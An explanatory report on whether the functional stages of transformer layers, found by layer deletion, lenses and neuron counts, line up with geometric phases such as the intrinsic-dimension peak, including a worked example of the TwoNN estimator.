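# Functional stages and geometric phases across transformer layers: do they share the same boundaries?

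## Two ways of dividing a transformer's layers

A large language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which passes the text through a stack of layers in sequence. The layers have the same structure but different weights, which are the numbers set during training, and neighbouring layers seem to form groups that do different jobs. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, have drawn the boundaries between these groups in two ways. Some look at what each layer contributes to the prediction, while others measure the shape of the model's internal data at each layer without considering the prediction. The two methods won't necessarily place the boundaries at the same layers.

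### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix then replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The running example here is a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the dimensions of all five models that Cheng, Doimo and colleagues studied in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024).

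Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The MLP processes each position separately. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual kind for language models, each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the vector at the last token can therefore hold information about the whole text, and the model uses that vector to predict the next token.

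Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, written at the AI company Anthropic, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. If $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes from it, then

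$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The output of layer 32 is therefore the original embedding plus 32 additions. A normalization step rescales that vector, and an output matrix $W_U$ (the "unembedding") turns it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the scores to probabilities.

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers usually give a layer's position as its relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. For example, layer 8 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.25.

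### Finding out what a layer does

Every layer adds to a vector of the same length, so an experimenter can skip a layer, reorder the layers, or stop early and read off a prediction. Most of the functional tools depend on this.

The bluntest method is layer deletion, which means skipping layer $\ell$, so that $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell$, and measuring how much the output changes. The method comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, removed single blocks from a trained 110-layer network that has the same kind of running sum as a transformer. Performance barely changed, except when they removed one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. When they removed any layer from VGG, a design without the running sum, performance fell to chance. They explained the difference by counting paths. A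 signal can go through each block or around it, so three blocks make eight paths, and removing one block leaves four of them intact. VGG has a single path, so any deletion breaks it. When they shuffled the residual network's blocks, the error rose gradually with the amount of shuffling.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied both operations to language models. Their layer swap runs two adjacent layers in reverse order, such as layer 12 before layer 11. They measured the damage by how often the model's top prediction stayed the same and by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another that is zero when the two are identical.

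Deleting layers is a good way to find which ones matter, but it explains little about why. If deleting a layer has little effect, the layer may do little, its neighbours may do the same job, or later layers may correct the error, which is called self-repair. A large effect is also ambiguous, because the later layers may have received vectors unlike any in training.

A probe, a small classifier trained on one layer's activations (the vectors the model computes there), tests more directly what information the layer holds. Lad and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to decide whether a word shared by two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank", meant the same thing in both. The experimenter has to choose the labels beforehand, though, as course notes from the interpretability group Bau Lab point out, and different labels may single out different layers. Drawing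 on earlier work, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that a probe can also succeed by using features that have nothing to do with how the model performs. A good score therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

The logit lens needs no labels. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in a post called *interpreting GPT*. The idea is to take the vector partway up the stack and apply the final normalization and output matrix to it at once, as if all the remaining layers added nothing:

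$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

In the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the lens often gives nonsense at first, then words of roughly the right kind, then something close to the final answer well before the last layer. After the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". The vectors looked more like the output than the input after the very first layer, whereas nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from one to the other.

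It is a little surprising that the method works. A model could compute exactly the same function while rotating all its vectors at every layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights, and the lens would then return gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. The running sum makes it easy to keep the same coordinates from one layer to the next, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

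Some models are less obliging. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top guess was often just the input token, in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, on a sample passage, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. Its readings of that model also systematically favoured certain words, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers on their measure. Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned offset $b_\ell$:

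$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The correction allows for vectors that the model has rotated, shifted or stretched between layers, according to the *Tuned Lens* software documentation. Belrose and colleagues train it to reproduce the model's own final distribution rather than the true next word, because training on the true next word might teach the correction things about language that the model has not learned.

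That choice of target has a drawback, according to the developers of a newer tool, the Jacobian lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays their criticism that when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to miss it and jump to the final answer. The Jacobian lens multiplies $h_\ell$ by a matrix $J_\ell$ before reading it out. This matrix describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final vector, averaged over many prompts and positions. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), puts the Jacobian lens's useful range at about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. Below that range the readings are noisy, and above it they just reproduce the output. So even among functional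 approaches, the layer at which a prediction seems to form may depend on the lens.

### The shape of a cloud of vectors

The geometric accounts start from different data, the vectors a model produces at each layer for the last token of many short texts. With 10,000 texts, each layer has a cloud of 10,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and these accounts study the cloud's shape.

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a cloud of activations is the number of independent directions needed to describe the cloud locally, which is usually far smaller than the number of components in each vector. A sheet of paper hanging in a room, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two. Locating a speck on the sheet takes three numbers when measuring from the walls, but only two when measuring along the paper. The intrinsic dimension stays two if the sheet is bent or rolled up, even though the paper then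 extends in all three directions of the room.

The bending substantially affects the count. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) examined the last hidden layer of an image network. A method that finds only flat directions needed about 200 of them to cover 90% of the variation, whereas their estimate of the intrinsic dimension, based on distances between neighbouring points, was about 18.

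They also tracked the estimate from layer to layer, and these measurements provide much of the evidence for geometric phases in depth. The dimension rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output, in a profile they called a hunchback. When they plotted dimension against relative depth for 14 image networks, the curves nearly coincided. In two large families of networks, VGG and ResNet, the peak reached 100 to 120 dimensions at a relative depth between 0.2 and 0.4. A VGG network with random weights had a flat profile, so training produces the hump. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, a separate study from 2019, also found expansion followed by reduction in two image networks. Cheng and colleagues later found a peak in language models, and they describe it as a high-dimensional phase.

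The sheet of paper is a helpful but inexact picture. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved that the true intrinsic dimension can never rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, a condition they argue almost all network designs meet. Such a layer can squash a sheet into a line but cannot do the reverse. Yet the estimated dimension does rise, both in image networks and in the three language models they tested. In theory, the true dimension in language models is zero, because a finite vocabulary yields only separate points.

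In the early layers the points move apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which raises the estimated dimension. The resulting curve closely follows a measure of entropy that reflects how evenly the variation is spread over different directions. The curve can still help locate boundaries, because its rise and fall recurs in models that different teams trained separately and so marks a real change of some kind. But it would be rash to read its height as the number of features a model represents.

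Another geometric tool compares layers by checking whether a text's nearest neighbour in the cloud at layer 10, for example, is still close to it at layer 11 or layer 20. If most neighbours stay together, the layers arrange the texts in much the same way, and a sudden change in neighbours suggests a border. Cheng and colleagues use a score of this kind, information imbalance, which is near 0 when neighbours in one layer predict neighbours in the other and near 1 when they do not. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also measures the similarity between two sets of vectors that a model computes from the same inputs.

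### Stages, phases and three boundaries

In this report, a stage is a run of layers that do the same kind of work, and a phase is a run of layers over which some geometric measurement follows one pattern, such as staying high or staying low. The literature doesn't use these terms consistently. Lad and colleagues, for example, describe their scheme both as four stages and as a "four-phase framework".

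A stage border need not be a phase border, so whether the two coincide has to be measured. In nostalgebraist's example, rotating the whole cloud at some layer preserves every distance, dimension estimate and list of neighbours, but it would completely change the logit lens's output. A phase border can also occur without a stage border. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions so large that they dominate any comparison between layers before and after it. Once they removed those two dimensions, the remaining change with depth was smooth, so a sharp geometric border can come from two coordinates out of thousands.

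The functional division has four stages, separated by three boundaries. The first stage is detokenization, in which the model assembles tokens into words and names. The second is feature building, which Lad and colleagues call "feature engineering", in which the model builds up their meaning in context. The third is prediction ensembling, in which many components together favour particular next tokens. The fourth is residual sharpening, in which the final layers suppress leftover candidates.

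The first of these names is older than the scheme. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described neurons in early layers that respond to the last piece of a split word, such as the "ing" of "Trending", and wrote that early layers "de-tokenize". In late layers they found neurons that do the reverse, spelling a word out piece by piece. They called this overall account of the layers very preliminary.

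Geometry could strengthen these labels because it is measured largely independently of them. Computing an intrinsic dimension requires only a sample of text, without labelled examples or a hand-picked task. The functional signs are less independent of one another than they look. The logit lens uses the output matrix $W_U$, and so does the usual method for finding neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens, so an oddity in that matrix could affect both. Distances between vectors in the middle of the model do not involve $W_U$. If a break in the geometry fell at the same layer as a change in function, two quite different methods would agree on the boundary.

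A match can also happen by chance. If any geometric landmark within three layers of a functional boundary counts, each boundary covers seven of the 32 layers and the three together cover up to 21, so a landmark placed at random could match about two times in three. A peak makes a chance match easier still, because its start, top or end could serve as the landmark. The choice of text matters too. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) found that intrinsic dimension rises and collapses in earlier layers for grammatical words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns and verbs, so the same model can have its phases at different depths for different tokens.

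Comparing the two literatures side by side is therefore only a start. The course notes *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarize the four stages and then the high-dimensional phase, but don't line up their layers. A better test uses models whose geometric phases occur at unusual layers. In OPT-6.7B, one of the five models that Cheng and colleagues measured, the main peak in dimension starts about ten layers later than in the others. If the peak marks a change in function, that change should also come about ten layers later in OPT-6.7B.

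## The four-stage hypothesis from deleting and swapping layers

Checking whether a change of function comes late in OPT-6.7B requires knowing where it comes in other models. Lad and colleagues propose an answer for 16 models, none from the OPT family. They wanted to reconcile two views of how a model uses its layers. In the first, called iterative inference, every layer does much the same thing and moves the vector a little closer to the right prediction. In the second, particular components have specialized functions, such as copying a pattern from earlier in the text. Stages are a compromise in which neighbouring layers share a function, and that function changes a few times between the first layer and the last.

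### Running layers in the wrong order

The models come from five families: GPT-2, Pythia (a series for research on language models), Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They are small by current standards, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights and 12 to 48 layers. Their layers differ slightly. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, while in GPT-2, Phi and Llama the MLP runs after attention and can use its output. The test text was one million tokens from random passages of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The main deletion and swap results cover eight models, four from GPT-2 and four from Pythia.

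Lad and colleagues paired each swap with a deletion. If the swap runs the layers in the order 1-2-4-3-5, the matching deletion runs 1-2-4-5, so the two differ only in whether layer 3 runs late or not at all. Writing $h$ for the vector that comes out of layer 2, the three cases are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{normal:}\quad & h + F_3(h) + F_4(h + F_3(h))\\
\text{swapped:}\quad & h + F_4(h) + F_3(h + F_4(h))\\
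\text{deleted:}\quad & h + F_4(h).
\end{aligned}$$

Swapping two layers would change nothing if neither layer's contribution depended on what the other had added. In the middle of the models, swapping did change the output, but it did less harm than deleting a layer, so a layer that runs later than usual still does useful work. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that the order of some operations doesn't matter, though they want more experiments before saying so firmly. Other researchers had seen the same thing in transformers that process images.

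Without any retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which is how often their top prediction for the next token is correct. A model that originally predicted half of tokens correctly would still get 36% to 47.5% right. This loss is surprisingly small for a network missing a whole layer. Scores on three standard benchmarks, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA, followed a similar trend.

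The range excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping that layer broke every model, whatever its size or family. The broken models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the predictions of GPT-2 models stayed largely the same.

Taken alone, the damage from deleting and swapping layers divides a model into a fragile start, a sturdy middle and, in some models, a fragile end. It does not show the boundary between feature building and prediction ensembling, because both stages lie in the sturdy middle, so the four-stage division depends on other evidence.

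### Why the middle can spare a layer

Lad and colleagues attribute the middle layers' robustness to self-repair and to redundant paths like those Veit and colleagues counted in image networks. But this explanation would apply equally to all the middle layers, and a closer look at the swapped layers suggests that these layers form two groups.

For this they used Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, and compared layer outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They measured how closely a moved layer's output resembled its own output in its normal place, and how closely it resembled the output of the layer it had replaced. As a baseline, they compared neighbouring layers in the untouched model.

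Moved layers mostly produced outputs quite similar to their normal ones. In the feature-building region, however, a moved MLP's output was even more similar to that of the layer it replaced than to its own normal output. This fits iterative inference, since a layer that can substitute for its neighbour probably performs much the same function. About halfway through the model, the similarity to the replaced layer dropped sharply. From there on, the MLPs' outputs stayed close to normal wherever the MLPs were placed, and became closer to orthogonal to those of their neighbours. Lad and colleagues interpret the drop in similarity as the boundary between feature building and prediction ensembling.

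A swap can therefore be harmless for two reasons. Before the midpoint, neighbouring MLPs seem to be partly interchangeable. After it, they write in unrelated directions and may not interfere with each other. The scheme describes the third stage as an ensemble even though its MLPs look specialized. These descriptions are compatible because two vectors at right angles can both have positive components along a third, so two quite different MLPs can favour the same token.

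In the second half of Pythia-1.4B, the outputs of neighbouring attention components also approached right angles, but in GPT-2 XL they grew more alike. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 XL has room for more repetition because it has 48 layers, compared with Pythia-1.4B's 24. With only one model of each kind, it is hard to tell whether the number of layers is the cause.

A competing explanation for this robustness is that adjacent layers counteract each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that they do so systematically in five of seven major open models. If a layer's neighbour would have undone much of its work anyway, deleting the layer might do little damage even without an ensemble of redundant components.

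### Joining tokens

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) points out that before Lad and colleagues made detokenization the first stage, other researchers had seen models assemble names such as "Beats Music" in their early layers.

Lad and colleagues list catastrophic damage from deletion among the signs of this stage. The first layer is the only one that receives bare token vectors, and they regard it as an extension of the embedding that moves these vectors into the coordinates the rest of the model uses. Without it, every later layer gets input unlike any it received in training. This explanation has little to do with joining tokens, so a model could break in this way whether or not its early layers assemble words.

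Attention gives better evidence. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head draws on earlier positions with its own set of weights. Lad and colleagues averaged how much weight the heads in each layer placed on the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Early layers strongly favoured nearby tokens, as expected if they join the pieces of words and names, and this preference faded with depth.

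They also looked for heads that join the pieces of a split word, which earlier work had called subjoiner heads. They built 16-token inputs in which the last four tokens spelled a single word, such as "shenanigans" or "circumnavigate", and compared them with inputs that did not end in a split word. In Pythia-2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 carried information from the earlier pieces of the word to its last piece. The last piece attended most to the first piece and less to each one after that. The comparison inputs did not show this pattern.

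None of this shows where the stage ends. The head is in layer 2 of 32, but Lad and colleagues write that such mechanisms are more common throughout the first half of the models, and a preference that fades gradually has no obvious last layer. Busigin and Pinter (2026) later found in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that joining subwords takes 1 to 5 layers in some models and 5 to 10 in others, depending on how the model encodes word order.

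### Meaning without a prediction

Lad and colleagues base the second stage on the probe that decides whether "bank" means the same thing in two sentences. In all five model families, its accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then declines. They also cite older experiments that edit a model's factual knowledge, which suggest that facts reside in the MLPs of middle layers, and other probes that found information about sentiment, truth and time there.

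The probe's accuracy does peak, but even the best layers get only a little over 60% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. The whole rise and fall is several percentage points. Accuracy starts rising in the earliest layers, so by this measure feature building is already under way during detokenization. The probe is therefore more useful for locating the end of the second stage than its beginning.

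For the other half of the argument, Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to get a next-token distribution at each layer and computed its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. For GPT-2, entropy ranges from zero for a certain prediction to 15.6 bits for a distribution spread evenly over all 50,257 tokens. Entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers, then declined steadily from around the midpoint. So the middle layers already contain some information about what words mean, but the model has apparently not yet turned it into a prediction.

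A lens that cannot yet decode the model's vectors might also give a high entropy. The tuned lens is meant to correct this weakness.

The revised paper mistakenly describes the KL divergence between the early predictions and the final one as low in the early and middle layers. Its plots for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi show the divergence starting high and falling later, and its next section likewise describes a steady decline that begins around the middle.

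### Neurons for and against a token

The evidence for the third and fourth stages comes largely from counting two kinds of neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues developed the method in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), and Wes Gurnee co-wrote both papers.

A neuron in an MLP computes a single number, its activation, from the vector at the current position. It then adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. To estimate what this does to the prediction, one applies the output matrix to the fixed vector:

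$$e = w_{\text{out}}\,W_U.$$

The result $e$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry is how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's score per unit of activation. Most neurons change the scores of many tokens slightly. The interesting ones strongly affect a small group of related tokens and have almost no effect on the rest.

Two statistics pick these out. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $e$, then

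$$\text{skew} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(e-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(e-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}.$$

Kurtosis is large when a few entries lie far from the rest, and the sign of the skew gives their direction. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron raises 50 tokens out of 50,000 by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, its skew is about 32 and its kurtosis is close to 1,000. If it lowers those 50 tokens instead, the skew becomes −32 and the kurtosis stays the same. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

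In GPT-2 medium, for example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which usually stand for years. Another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Other neurons split the vocabulary, raising the score of every token that begins with a space and lowering the rest, but these are identified by the high variance of their effects on token scores.

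They then counted prediction and suppression neurons in each layer of five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random weights. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about the halfway point until close to the end, where suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, which alone might have produced the pattern. The result was largely the same in five Pythia models, which use separate matrices, so the shared matrix is probably not the cause.

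Lad and colleagues extended the count to their 16 models and again found prediction neurons appearing around the midpoint. In the 2024 version of the paper, which covered 11 models, their number peaked at about 85% of the depth and was falling by about the 90% point. As their number rose, the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one fell faster. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models, and its divergence also fell more slowly.

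That correlation is suggestive, but both of the quantities it compares use $W_U$. The neuron count also measures only direct effects on the output. A neuron in layer 5 may have most of its influence through the 27 layers above it, and this method would miss that influence. The scarcity of prediction neurons in the first half might therefore partly reflect what the method can detect. The change in swapped layers is valuable partly because it comes at a similar depth and doesn't depend on $W_U$.

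The shares of prediction and suppression neurons also vary widely between model families. Phi models reach nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons in a layer, roughly five to eight times the density in GPT-2. Even in Phi, most neurons in the layer are neither kind. If the third stage were defined to start at the first layer with, say, 5% prediction neurons, the definition might work for Phi, but GPT-2 might never reach the threshold.

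### Testing the ensemble

Some neurons promote years as the next token, and others suppress them. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the group they suppress. They suggest that these neurons become active when a year, for instance, is plausible but uncertain. Combining many neurons with partly independent errors could then give a better estimate than any single neuron, which is the idea behind the name "prediction ensembling".

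Lad and colleagues tested it on words that end in "-ing". They gave GPT-2 XL 24-token passages, half of which continued with a token ending in "-ing". They then chose 32 prediction and suppression neurons with a strong effect on such tokens, and trained probes on the activations of single neurons and groups of neurons one token earlier.

Every group of neurons did better than any single neuron. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model itself, while groups of prediction neurons sometimes beat it. However, the probe has an easier task, since it answers only one yes-or-no question while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. The groups' advantage over single neurons matters more, because it shows that information about the next token is spread over many neurons. These neurons add their outputs to the same vector, but the model may not weigh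 them as the probe does, since the probe learned its own weights from labelled examples.

### The last tenth

In roughly the last tenth of the layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLPs' outputs grow larger. Lad and colleagues also removed MLPs and attention separately in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B, and removing an MLP did more damage in the final layers. In the 2024 version, they also report that the models keep approaching their final distribution after prediction neurons begin to decline, sometimes faster than before, so something else must be causing this.

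Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) renamed this stage from "residual sharpening" to "residual calibration" in the NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The prediction often gets narrower, as the original name implies, but in some Pythia models the entropy rises again in the final layers. The neurons could flatten a prediction by suppressing the leading candidate or sharpen it by suppressing the rivals. The published abstract also calls the scheme a hypothesis, whereas the June 2025 revision called it a framework.

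The new name fits other findings. Joshi et al. (2025) tested several open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found a distinct run of upper layers that corrects the models' confidence. Gurnee and colleagues had described one way a model could do this. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has a large output vector that lies almost entirely in directions that $W_U$ maps close to zero. When the neuron fires, the residual stream gets larger, and the final normalization scales the whole stream back down, including the parts that determine the token scores. The scores move closer together, which makes the prediction less certain but hardly changes the ranking of the tokens. Since this neuron has almost no direct effect on any token's score, a count of suppression neurons would probably miss it.

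The signs of the last stage don't always occur together, either. GPT-2 has the late rise in suppression neurons, yet swapping its last two layers leaves its performance mostly intact. The last stage is also harder to identify in the smallest models because they have so few layers. The last tenth of GPT-2 XL is about five layers, but in the 12-layer GPT-2 small it is only one, and nobody can tell a one-layer stage from a final layer that is simply unusual.

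### Where the boundaries fall

The approximate depths, with the layers they would imply in a model of 32 layers, are as follows.

| Boundary | What changes | Relative depth | Layer of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Attention to nearby tokens fades; probe accuracy rises | No clear value, somewhere in the first half | Unclear |
| Middle | Entropy starts to fall; prediction neurons appear; swapped MLPs stop resembling the layers they replace | About 0.5 | About 16 |
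| Last | Prediction neurons decline; suppression neurons outnumber them | About 0.85 to 0.9 | About 27 to 29 |

The evidence differs for each boundary, and no single measurement shows all four stages. Damage from deletion separates the layers into three regions at most. Entropy gives two, since it starts high and then falls, although it rises again in the late layers of some models. Neuron counts give three, but they group detokenization with feature building because neither stage has many neurons of either kind. Placing the boundaries in a new model therefore requires choosing a measurement for each one and deciding how far a gradual curve must move to count as a change. The middle boundary is the best supported because several signs of it appear at similar depths, and one of them does not involve $W_U$.

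Looped models, which pass the vector through the same block of layers several times, give some idea of how general the pattern is. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in both looped and ordinary models, and found that the looped ones tended to resemble the ordinary ones. In most of the looped models, these neurons were mainly in the final layers outside the loop, which run only once.

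Blayney and colleagues also measured how widely each layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens. In a Llama model converted to use loops, every pass through the layers had a profile much like the ordinary Llama's, with an average correlation of 0.89. The model Huginn-0125 showed no such resemblance (correlation −0.24). They attribute this to its repeated normalization, which keeps any vector from growing very large. So this order of stages is common, but a transformer can evidently work without it.

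Lad and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They describe the boundaries as fuzzy and accept that several stages can occur in the same layer. They also can't say why GPT-2 and Pythia behave differently, because the two families differ in training, number of layers, and how attention and MLPs are arranged.

Their most important caveat for any comparison with geometry is that different tokens may take different paths through the model. The attention and entropy curves average over many tokens, so a change that looks gradual could be abrupt for each token but happen at different layers for different tokens. Neuron counts can't show whether this happens, because they are computed from the model's weights and don't depend on the input text.

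## The high-dimensional phase in five language models

Intrinsic dimension, unlike a neuron count, depends on the input text. Cheng and colleagues estimated it at every layer of OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, then tested what information the vectors contain at the layers where it is highest. Their study is the main attempt to link a geometric phase in language models to a function.

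Their texts came from Bookcorpus (novels), the Pile and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). From each collection they took 50,000 different sequences of 20 tokens, which could stop anywhere in a sentence, and split them into five samples of 10,000 to see how much the results varied. They kept only the vector at the last token of each sequence. Twenty tokens is short, but the results were very similar when they repeated the Pile experiments on Pythia and OPT with 128 tokens.

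### Dimension from distances

Nobody can look at a cloud in 4,096 dimensions and count its directions, so the estimate has to come from the distances between points. The basic method, TwoNN (for "two nearest neighbours"), comes from Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it takes the distance $r_1$ to the nearest other point and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest, and divides them:

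$$\mu = \frac{r_2}{r_1}.$$

This ratio carries information about dimension because the volume within a distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension. To double the volume, one has to go twice as far along a line, but only 41% farther on a sheet and 7% farther in ten dimensions. In a high-dimensional cloud, then, the second neighbour is usually barely farther away than the first. If the points around a given point are about equally dense as far out as its second neighbour, the ratio follows

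$$P(\mu \le x) = 1 - x^{-d} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1.$$

The density itself drops out of this formula, so crowded and sparse parts of the cloud can contribute to the same estimate. Facco and colleagues find $d$ by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the ratios. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give a version that is easier to do by hand. For $n$ points,

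$$\hat d = \frac{n-1}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

Here is the calculation for five invented points.

| Point | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $\mu$ | $\ln \mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.182 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.40 | 0.336 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 0.588 |
| E | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.50 | 0.916 |

The logarithms add up to 2.071, so the estimate is 4 / 2.071, or about 1.9, which suggests that the points lie on a two-dimensional sheet. If the second neighbours had been only 0.5%, 2%, 3.5%, 6% and 10% farther away than the first, the sum would have been 0.213 and the estimate about 19. Five points are far too few in practice, because the standard error would be more than half the dimension. With 10,000 points, the standard error falls to about 1% of the dimension if the assumption about density holds.

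The estimate depends only on the ratios, so multiplying every vector by the same factor doesn't change it. A peak therefore can't come from vectors simply getting longer from one layer to the next.

Facco and colleagues tried the method on clouds of 2,500 points whose dimension they knew. It gave 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube. It gave only 6.05 for a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, because a few points had a very distant second neighbour. When they discarded the largest tenth of the ratios, the estimate rose to 22.16.

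### The choice of scale

TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, so noise can hide the shape of the data. Denti and colleagues show this with 5,000 points on a spiral, each moved slightly at random. The true dimension is 1, because one number gives a point's position along the spiral. TwoNN estimates 2.99, because at short distances the noise spreads the points in all three directions of the space.

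Their own estimator, GRIDE, compares neighbours that are farther away. For a chosen scale $k$, it divides the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour by the distance to the $k$-th. If $\mu$ is this ratio, then $u = \mu^{-d}$ is the share of the larger neighbourhood's volume that lies inside the smaller one. Where the points are evenly dense, $u$ has the probability density

$$p(u) = \frac{u^{k-1}(1-u)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)} \quad \text{for } 0 < u < 1,$$

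where $B$ is a standard function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $k=1$ gives TwoNN again. For larger $k$ there is no simple formula for the estimate, so a program searches for the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. On the spiral, the 100th and 200th neighbours give 2.70, the 250th and 500th give 1.56, and the 750th and 1,500th give 0.997.

GRIDE works only if the density is even out to the $2k$-th neighbour, so the scale can't be too large. When the neighbourhoods include much of the dataset, the estimate falls towards 1 whatever the true dimension. Cheng and colleagues therefore plotted the estimate against $k$ and chose by eye a value where the curve was roughly flat. They used one value for all the layers of a model on a given collection of text. It was usually around 32, and ranged from 16 to 128 for ordinary text. Halving or doubling it hardly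 affected the shape of the curves of dimension across layers.

The scale also matters for the proof by Schulte and Rügamer that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. They point out that the proof applies to GRIDE as well as TwoNN, because both are meant to estimate the same quantity. But the proof concerns the limit of ever smaller distances, and an estimate with $k=32$ is far from that limit. A real sheet of paper is strictly three-dimensional because it has some thickness, but at ordinary distances its estimated dimension is two. If a layer stretched the thickness a thousandfold, the estimate would rise to three without contradicting the proof. A rising curve may therefore mean that variation in some directions, previously negligible, has become large enough to affect the estimate at the chosen scale. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model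 Representations* (2026) estimates the dimension of representations in Qwen3-8B and seven other models at six scales, from 16 to 512 neighbours.

### Where the peak lies

In all five models, Cheng and colleagues found an intrinsic dimension on the order of 10 in a 4,096-dimensional space. In Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, the main peak starts at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20, or relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.6. In OPT, it lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23, or 0.53 to 0.72. The middle functional boundary, at about layer 16 in a model of this size, would fall well inside the peak in the first four models and just before it in OPT.

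All five models also have a second peak towards the end, which is lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two are equally high. Cheng and colleagues don't analyze this second peak further, although it is near the depths where Lad and colleagues place their last boundary.

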